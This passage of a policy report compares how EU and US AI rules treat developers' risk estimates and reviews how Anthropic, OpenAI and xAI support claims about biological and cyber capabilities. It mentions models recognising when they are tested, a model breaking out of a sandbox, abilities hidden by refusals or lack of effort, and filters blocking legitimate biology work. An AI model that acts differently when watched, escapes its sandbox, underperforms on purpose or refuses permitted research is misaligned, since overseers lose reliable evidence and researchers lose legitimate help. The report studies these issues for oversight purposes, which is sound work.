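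With each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let a reader see, for example, whether the model gave wrong answers or refused to answer. Five samples will usually reveal a common problem but will often miss a less common one. If half the transcripts have a fault, the chance of seeing it at least once in five samples is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If a tenth have it, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the reader would need 29 samples to be 95% sure of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so the five work best as a first look. The Office also has to trust the developer to choose them at random.

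A developer can avoid some of the duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. This is the AI version of read-across in chemicals. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer must know enough about how the reference model works and must justify the comparison in its report. The exception for older models is the weak point, because having been on sale in early 2025 isn't much evidence of safety.

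Signatories must normally have independent evaluators assess the model too. The only two exceptions are when the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" and when the developer looked early but couldn't find anyone qualified. Measure 7.4 requires the developer to explain in the report which exception applies and why. A developer that couldn't find an evaluator must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, so in principle the missing evaluation counts against the model.

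The public sees much less of the report than the AI Office does. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. An outside biologist who could spot a bad assumption about laboratory work may therefore never see it, unless the AI Office asks for their help.

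### The White House accord

The US has no federal law of this kind. Instead, on September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

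In early December, the administration and the companies set dates for this, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
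| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, names no agency to supervise it and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. An auditor could confirm that a developer has a procedure for estimating biological risk without looking at any of the estimates. Even so, the accord could be useful if it gets auditors into companies a year before Illinois requires them, because few people have experience of this work.

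A federal law could replace some of this. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19 one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in place. The bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects them to have difficulty, partly because Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

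### What happens when the developer doesn't know

None of these laws has a general "not available" entry for dangerous capabilities. EPA's PFAS rule has a general entry of this kind, and the EU's own form has a narrower one for energy use. The AI laws handle missing information in different ways, and sometimes don't address it.

| Gap | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| The developer didn't test for a capability | No entry required | Generally a breach of the code for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
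| The test was inconclusive | A summary of the result | The result, the uncertainty and a suitable safety margin |
| No outsider evaluated the model | A summary of how far outsiders took part, which may be "not at all" | A justification |
| The developer lacks facts about an incident | No entry required, but it may amend its report later | A record of what is missing, followed by updates |
| The developer is withholding something | A description of the redaction and the reason for it | The AI Office sees nearly everything, and the public sees a summary |

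The American laws deal better with information a developer withholds than with information it doesn't have. A developer that blacks out part of a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. A reader can therefore tell that the developer has a result and is withholding it.

A developer that never tested for a risk can leave it out of its transparency report. For example, a report might cover biological weapons and cyberattacks but not mention chemical weapons. To find out what happened, a reader has to compare the report with the developer's framework. If the developer promised a chemical weapons test in the framework, it either skipped the test or failed to summarise it, and both are violations. If it made no such promise, the omission is probably lawful. A line in the report reading "chemical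 weapons: not tested" would spare the reader this comparison.

The EU code's rules on serious incidents handle missing information best. These incidents include deaths and major security breaches in which a model played a part. Developers must report the facts "to the best of their knowledge". They may give approximate dates, and they must state in the report which required information they don't yet have. A first report might read: "Began between March 3 and March 9. Prompts used: not yet known, because the customer has not sent its logs." The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

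New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but neither law requires them to list what they haven't found out. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report. A developer will often know very little after 72 hours, so it would help if New York's office added a "not yet known" box to its form.

The EU code doesn't offer the same option for the risks themselves, so a developer with almost no evidence about a risk still has to estimate it. It can give a wide range and explain how little evidence supports it, which is probably better than leaving the estimate blank. But it could also write "moderate" because that looks like an answer, and the AI Office would have to read the justification carefully to notice how little evidence there was.

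### When a wrong estimate is a false statement

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban presumably covers interviews and blog posts, since it isn't limited to official reports. It exempts good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". New York's law has the same ban and exception. Illinois will ban false statements from January 1, 2027, a year before it requires any transparency reports, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

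California's legislators added the exception by amending the bill, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. The analysis also lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty applies only to large developers, although the ban also covers smaller ones.

To qualify for the exception, a developer must act both reasonably and in good faith. A developer that honestly believes its model is harmless but never checked has acted in good faith but not reasonably. If it publishes a defensible estimate that its own staff don't believe, the estimate may be reasonable, but the developer isn't acting in good faith. A careful estimate that turns out to be wrong meets both requirements.

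Courts have had little time to interpret these words. But American securities law has long dealt with a similar problem, because companies selling shares make predictions that nobody can check at the time. Under the SEC's Rule 175, adopted in 1979, a forecast in certain company filings is fraudulent only if someone shows that the company had no reasonable basis for it or didn't make it in good faith. If a company predicts revenue of $50 million and earns $30 million, the shortfall alone doesn't make the forecast fraudulent. The forecast might be fraudulent if the finance director had called $50 million impossible in an email the week before it was made.

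Rule 175 puts the burden of proof on the person challenging the forecast. SB 53 doesn't specify who has to prove that a statement was reasonable. Who bears that burden could decide many cases, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how it reached its estimate.

The Supreme Court considered opinions more generally in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes. When it sold shares in 2005, it told investors that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued, arguing that the statement was false because the contracts were illegal.

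The Court disagreed. An opinion that the speaker sincerely holds is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But the Court described other ways in which an opinion can get a company into trouble:

- The company doesn't actually hold the opinion.
- The opinion contains a false fact. If a company says it believes its televisions have the best picture because it uses a patented technology that its rivals lack, the claim about the technology has to be true.
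- The company leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer could mislead investors, because they would expect it to have asked one.

The Court limited the last of these. A company doesn't have to disclose every fact that weighs against its opinion, such as the doubts of one junior lawyer when six senior ones approved. Readers must also consider any caveats, and an investor who sues has to identify the particular facts the company left out.

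*Omnicare* concerned a different law, and a California court wouldn't have to follow it, but its reasoning fits risk estimates well. The table applies that reasoning to an invented statement by a developer: "We believe this model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons."

| What the developer knew but left out | Likely result under *Omnicare*'s reasoning |
|---|---|
| Its own safety staff had reached the opposite conclusion, and its managers agreed with them | False, because the developer didn't hold the opinion |
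| It had run no biology tests | Probably misleading, because readers would expect some |
| It had tested only the version that refuses dangerous questions | Arguably misleading, if readers would expect testers to get past the refusals |
| One of its 12 reviewers disagreed | Probably not misleading |
| Nothing important; its tests were good, but an attacker later found a way to use the model | Neither false nor misleading |

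The third row would be the hardest to decide, because SB 53 doesn't specify whose expectations count. An expert in AI testing would expect the developer to have tested a version without refusals, but an ordinary reader might never have thought about it.

Usefully, this standard depends on facts a court can determine, such as whether the developer ran a test, which version it used and what its reviewers wrote, rather than on whether a model would really help a novice build a weapon, which a court can't determine. Someone still has to obtain those facts, and SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Illinois's law has similar protections, but New York's final version left them out, according to MultiState.

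One objection is that developers will respond by saying less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about catastrophic risk in general. It applies especially to explanations of how an estimate was derived, since each extra fact a developer publishes could turn out to be false. Large developers have to publish their summaries, but they can keep them short and vague.

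*Omnicare* creates the opposite incentive, because a bare opinion also implies something about its basis. A developer that writes only "low risk" invites readers to assume that it did the usual tests. It can prevent this by adding "we did not test the version without refusals". If true, that sentence carries almost no legal risk, whereas an unsupported "low risk" carries quite a lot. So the ban should make developers somewhat more willing to admit gaps, although an embarrassing admission may still drive customers away. It is hard to predict how these incentives will balance out. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, fear of bad publicity may well matter more than the law.

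A good-faith standard is also poor at catching bias. The German banks' default estimates were too low on average, but a bank could probably have defended almost any single estimate as reasonable. A developer that resolves every doubt in its own favour could defend its estimates in the same way.

In the EU, by contrast, the Commission can fine a developer that answers a formal request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information, so an omission can be an offence even if everything the developer did say is true. The EU has no separate good-faith exception, but the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which probably protects developers who make honest mistakes despite taking care in much the same way.

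The American ban may also give some force to promises that are otherwise voluntary. If a developer announces that an independent auditor has checked its controls under the White House accord, it is making a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The accord would allow an audit that consisted of one afternoon spent reading policy documents. But if the developer left that out of the announcement, California's attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading, because most readers would expect an audit to involve more.

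## What developers' reports say about dangerous capabilities, and who has checked them

The largest AI developers published model reports before any law required them, so regulators can already see roughly what they will receive. The reports contain many test results, but developers usually state in only a sentence or two whether a model reaches a dangerous level. That conclusion often depends on unpublished data or on somebody's judgement about what the results mean.

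### Anthropic's claim that a model can't replace a weapons expert

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the few world-leading experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2. The table shows how Anthropic reached this conclusion.

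| Evidence | What Anthropic found | What the finding rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Automated design tests | The model's average score beat three quarters of 57 skilled people at designing RNA sequences. It also beat a standard software tool at predicting which modified virus shells would assemble | Measurement, using unpublished sequences |
| Expert ratings | Biologists gave its help a median of 2 out of 4. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4 | The judgement of a small panel |
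| A 16-hour planning exercise | Teams of general biologists did nearly as well as teams with specialists | Graders' judgement of five teams |
| Weaknesses that experts noticed | Few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported research findings and overconfident estimates | Anthropic's reading of the experts' comments |
| Conclusion | Below CB-2 | Anthropic's judgement that the weaknesses outweigh the scores |

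The model scored above the level Anthropic had defined as notable on both automated tests, which suggested danger. However, Anthropic regards the skills tested as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. The tests could therefore no longer be used to rule out CB-2, and the conclusion had to rest on the evidence from people.

That evidence was mixed. In the planning exercise, a harmless stand-in for weapons work, teams had to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, both concluded that generalists with the model had largely overcome their lack of expertise. That result alone seems fairly close to CB-2. But the specialists caught a subtle problem that the model had missed,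 and experts in other exercises found that some of the model's quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or were guesses. Anthropic reasonably decided that such faults would stop the model from replacing a real expert, but readers have no way to reproduce that judgment.

The experts also worked mostly with an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic had removed that version's safety training so that it wouldn't refuse. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were worse in this version than in the released one. If so, the exercises made the released model look less capable than it is, and Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

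Whether a model meets a threshold depends on the threshold's wording as well as the evidence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, which Anthropic accepts its models may do. Anthropic changed the wording to "functionally substitute", and its models don't meet the new version. The same test results could have led to the opposite conclusion under the old wording. Anthropic disclosed the change under a separate heading in its *Risk Report* (August 2026).

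Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its current model, Mythos 5.2, in November. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the conclusion but asked what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. In a new planning exercise, graders estimated that a team would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for a slightly earlier model. No team's plan has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that, say, 30 days and a feasibility score of 5 would change its conclusion, readers would know how close the model was to those thresholds. The STREAM checklist calls for this kind of commitment from developers.

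In its September report, Anthropic acknowledges that one of its tests is weak. The test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would form a virus but get past the screening for dangerous sequences that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one virus out of ten, and it would have had to meet them for all ten to raise even "low concern". But Anthropic warns that the automatic grader can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that would, and it plans to drop the test. It also says it may skip trials with people for models that don't advance the state of the art, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

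### OpenAI's claim that a model is dangerous

OpenAI calls its top risk level Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* announced the company's first model at this level.

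Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the main evidence. In an internal test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In a separate test led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI still had to judge that these successes covered enough systems to count as "many". It also had to decide how much the experts contributed, since the condition requires the model to work without them.

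This claim is easier to check than Anthropic's, because a single working attack is enough to prove the ability. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm whether they are real. After the maintainers fix the flaws, OpenAI could publish the details.

OpenAI gave its newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same rating in November on more mixed evidence. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the model ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

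A claim of danger can also serve a developer's image, as Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute noted about a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she objects that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate. The false-positive rate is important because a tool that reports 100 flaws, 90 of which don't exist, is much less useful than one that reports 20 real ones.

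OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology, one level below Critical. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new tests. In one, the model must predict the outcomes of experiments, using 21 results that seven academics haven't yet published. Because the results are unpublished, the model can't answer from memory, but outsiders can't repeat the test either. OpenAI calls this test exploratory, which is fair for such a small sample. In another test, the model must run a simulated laboratory and modify three harmless organisms. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology but wasn't confident about this.

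### Google's exams and xAI's refusal rates

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorts the biological tests in an earlier generation of model cards by type. Automatically graded question sets make up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI points out that readers can usually work out what a score on these sets means by looking at sample questions. Developers had published too little about the other kinds of test for anyone to do that.

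So a conclusion from Google may rest on firmer evidence but require more inference, since a score on virology questions doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers or whether a lack of knowledge was the obstacle.

xAI's announcement of Grok 4.6 leaves an even larger gap. xAI reports tests by the company LatchBio, in which the model refused 59.2% of the tasks that imitated misuse and completed 64.8% of routine biology tasks. The headline score, 62.1%, combines the two. xAI points out that no other model tested scored above 50% on both.

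The first figure means that Grok 4.6 didn't refuse about two in five of the misuse tasks. That might be harmless or serious, depending on how useful its answers were. The refusal rate can't settle this because it measures the model's behavior, not its capabilities. A developer can also raise a combined score by making the model better at routine work without making it any safer. To support a rule-out claim, xAI would need to test how much the model helps when it does comply.

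### Applying safeguards without proof of danger

When a developer can't rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, it can assume the model has it and apply the corresponding safeguards, which is called precautionary classification. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it released under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards without having established that the model needed them. In an internal trial, the model had improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons by a factor of 2.53, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, while stating that it had no definite proof the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

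Anthropic introduced safeguards that included filters to block dangerous answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for anyone who found a way past the filters, and monitoring of online forums for signs that someone had.

Precautionary classification is now routine. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it admits that it is hard to be sure. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as notable, and 0.58 on a virology exam on which experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold but still restricted access to some advanced biology as a precaution. The current models have similar restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the widely available version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research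 tasks and passes them to a weaker model. Organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos.

This resembles the cautious default values that regulators assign to steel importers, except that the developer sets the default and can relax it. The pressure to relax it comes from biologists and security researchers whose legitimate work the filters block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier model, Fable 5, by about 85% in August 2026. Anthropic kept blocking work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are just as strong. An outsider would need to test the filters to confirm that, because a drop in blocked requests could mean either fewer mistaken blocks or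 less protection.

A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous capability also has less reason to find out whether it does. Anthropic says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. That is sensible if the safeguards work, but the model's safety then depends on them, so there needs to be evidence that they work. The Next Web's headline about 133 million chats with contractors while the bioweapon filters were off shows why a description of the filters isn't enough.

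Developers don't always take the precautionary view. One of Anthropic's other thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and a model crosses it if research goes twice as fast. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. It concluded that the model was below the threshold. As thezvi objected, an interval that includes 2 can't rule out 2, and 32 of Anthropic's 100 recalculations gave 2 or more. (The estimate covers all causes of faster progress, so the part due to AI could be smaller.)

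The day after the release, according to thezvi, Anthropic told potential investors in a securities filing that it had met this threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models. The threshold covers acceleration the company observes or expects, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. But someone who read only the model report would have got the wrong impression.

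### What trials with novices have shown

Trials with novices avoid some of the guesswork in exams. Two of the largest compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the internet, and they gave very different results.

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran a study with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Novices worked on hard biology problems at a computer, sometimes for many hours. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), a large difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

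In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI in a real laboratory, on a series of harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of the group without. But people with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

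That interval is too wide to show whether AI helped, since it ranges from AI reducing the chance of success to AI more than doubling it. The percentages correspond to about four successes out of 77 people and five out of 76. Based on those counts, a rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. A developer who reported "no significant help" would be correct, but couldn't rule out that the model had nearly doubled a novice's chances.

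Larger trials would narrow the range, but they would be expensive. If 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 10% succeeded with it, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each person would need weeks of supervised laboratory time, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the end of the trial. The models in Active Site's trial are already well over a year old.

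The two trials used different people and different tasks, so dividing one result by the other would not measure the gap between performance on screen and in the laboratory. The trials do suggest that this gap is large and that a high exam score can greatly overstate what a novice will achieve in a laboratory.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on the protection offered by tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people supposedly can't learn from text. Its case study is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One determined person with plenty of time is a better model of an attacker than a volunteer in a summer study. But a single success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and making explosives takes different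 skills from growing a virus. More trials with ordinary volunteers won't resolve the disagreement, because it is about which people to test.

Test results are also becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to Infobae.

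### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

Outside reviewers often agree with developers' conclusions but find the reasons given for them inadequate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

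Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", which can matter in a small survey and is the same mistake as reading "not tested" as "no danger". METR expected Anthropic to publish a corrected version, and wrote a second review to match it.

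*Review of the CB risk determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar verdict on Mythos 5.1. The reviewers agree that the model is probably below CB-2, but note that this conclusion may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. They also estimate that people taking the RNA test had two to ten times the resources that Anthropic gave the model, so more resources might have raised its score. Their main complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of this risk, although it let outsiders examine the model for some others.

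AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies, made the same criticism in 2025. It argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly failed to explain why their results, which often looked strong, implied that their models were safe. Anthropic's September report does better because it lists the specific weaknesses behind its conclusion, but it still doesn't give a result that would have reversed that conclusion.

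Other researchers have scored what developers promise to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

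Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores on such a scale aren't surprising for a young industry. The raters also based their criteria on a framework that one of them had helped to write, so another team might have weighted the criteria differently. Their more useful finding is that the companies' commitments are vague. Every company scored under 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development. In states where the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, commitments this vague are very hard to violate.

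### Who tests the models before release

Some outside groups test models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, did so for the model behind Mythos 5.2, as did METR and Frontier Design Group. The contents list of OpenAI's report has separate sections for the institute's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra's alignment, meaning how far it behaves as its developer intends, and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning. A reader who sees the institute's name in a report still needs to check which risks it examined, because a test of alignment doesn't confirm anything about biological weapons.

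SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how a specialist evaluator can help. SecureBio received the model on October 26, 2026, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio had access to several versions, including one without biological safeguards, so it could assess the model's capabilities separately from its refusals.

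The outside test found no big jump in biological skill. But a version with only its external filters removed rarely refused requests to help get past DNA screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused in the same situation. The model's own training no longer provided a second layer of protection. OpenAI supplied a new version on November 6, which refused every such request. Versions with all the safeguards switched on had refused throughout. Without the outside test, the weakness might have reached the public unnoticed because the filters masked it.

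SecureBio tries to protect its independence through published rules. It sometimes accepts money from developers to cover its costs, but it discloses the funding and never accepts terms that depend on the result. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from its reports but can't remove unfavourable findings. It keeps some test questions entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them, which would suggest that a developer had trained on the others. The Gujarat auditors had no such protections before the reforms there. However, SecureBio's clients can still choose a different evaluator next time.

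In a review of a developer's reasoning, the reviewer instead reads the argument and asks for the evidence behind it. METR first did this in 2025 for a report on whether Claude models might sabotage their users' or developer's work. According to METR, Anthropic sent it redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR then asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic reports that METR and an internal team both endorsed its risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments, and that it substantially revised its account of the threats as a result.

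Each kind of check covers a different part of a developer's claim.

| Who checks | What they can confirm | What they can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute or commissioned evaluator that tests the model | Its scores and refusals on their own tests, for the versions they received | That a novice would succeed in a real laboratory, or that every later version behaves the same way |
| A reviewer with access to private evidence | Whether that evidence supports the developer's conclusion | That the developer handed over everything relevant |
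| An outside reader of the public report | Gaps and mistakes in the published reasoning | Anything that depends on unpublished data |
| A researcher who scores safety frameworks | What a developer has promised, and how precisely | Whether it keeps the promise |

Most of this checking is voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now demand an outside audit of its risk reports, but The Next Web reported that the trust hadn't asked for one.

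### Proposals for deeper access

Two papers from January 2026 set out what more thorough checking would require. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, deal with people who test models. Evaluators often have days instead of weeks, and two of them had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Usually they can only put questions to the model and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels:

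- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model. It might suit a small update.
- AL2 is "grey-box" access, which adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information about it. It might suit a release with much greater abilities.
- AL3 is "white-box" access, which lets evaluators see everything inside the model and retrain it. It might suit a model whose release depends on the test results.

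Retraining a model would help an evaluator find abilities hidden by its refusals or lack of effort. SecureBio had three weeks of access to GPT-6.2 Astra, including a version without safeguards, which was generous by recent standards. But querying that version still counts as black-box access under these definitions.

Developers reasonably object that an evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or dangerous details, and that arranging secure access takes up staff time shortly before a release. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage secure access with supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. These measures address the risk of leaks better than the demand on staff time, because AI developers release models much more often than most industries release comparable products.

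In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors examine the whole company as well as the model, including the company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making. They describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's claims. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and recommend that the leading developers move to the second soon.

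They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. An audit of a model's filters, for example, would expire if the developer loosened them. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. But the paper also calls for rules against shopping around for a friendly auditor, and for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

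If auditors at the second level had examined Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5.1, they could have read every expert's comments, checked that Anthropic hadn't left out an unfavourable exercise, and asked staff whether anyone had disagreed. They would still have had to judge whether a model with few original ideas and a habit of guessing could replace a weapons expert.

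## One biological-risk entry completed under four reporting rules

This invented example keeps the evidence the same and changes the reporting rule to show how much the entry depends on the rule. A developer has to complete one line of a model report, on whether the model materially helps novices with hazardous biology. The developer's published definition counts help as material if it raises novices' success rate by at least 10 percentage points. It has run one trial, using a harmless laboratory task as a stand-in for dangerous work. Two of 30 novices succeeded with only the internet, and four of 30 succeeded with the internet and the model.

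The difference is 6.7 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −8 to +22. The model may therefore hinder novices slightly, make no difference, or help them by twice as much as the definition requires. If the model made no difference, its group would still have at least four of the six successes about a third of the time by chance.

Real trials have the same problem. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that low completion rates limited what Active Site's laboratory trial could detect.

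### A bare answer

> Does the model materially help novices with hazardous biology? No.

The regulator learns only which box the developer ticked. The developer can defend ticking "no", since the difference was below 10 points and not statistically significant. But a more cautious developer with the same data might have ticked "yes", because twice as many novices succeeded with the model as without it. A developer that had run no trial could also have ticked "no", and its entry would look identical.

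A developer under this rule is tempted to pick whichever result suits it, because nobody will see the others. Active Site's trial produced several results to choose from. People with AI did slightly worse at completing all the core tasks. They did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap widened to 79.7% against 62.5% and became significant. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the core tasks as their main outcome before the trial, so readers know which result to put first. A ticked box wouldn't show whether a developer had also chosen its main outcome in advance.

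Almost no evidence could prove the answer wrong. If a larger trial later found a difference of 12 points, the developer could reply that its answer concerned hazardous work rather than the stand-in task, or that users had found better prompts since then.

### An answer with a stated derivation

> The model probably does not raise novices' success rate by 10 percentage points or more, which is our threshold, but we have low confidence in this answer. Our best estimate is an increase of about 7 points, with a 95% interval of −8 to +22 before allowing for any error in our assumptions. We randomly split 60 undergraduates with no laboratory training into two equal groups and compared how many people finished the whole task, a measure we chose before the trial. Two of 30 succeeded with the internet alone, and four of 30 succeeded with the internet and the model, which had its safeguards switched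 off. We assume that the stand-in task is about as hard to learn as the dangerous one and that our volunteers tried about as hard as an attacker would. We will conclude that the model meets the threshold if a trial with at least 100 people in each group shows a difference of 10 points or more.

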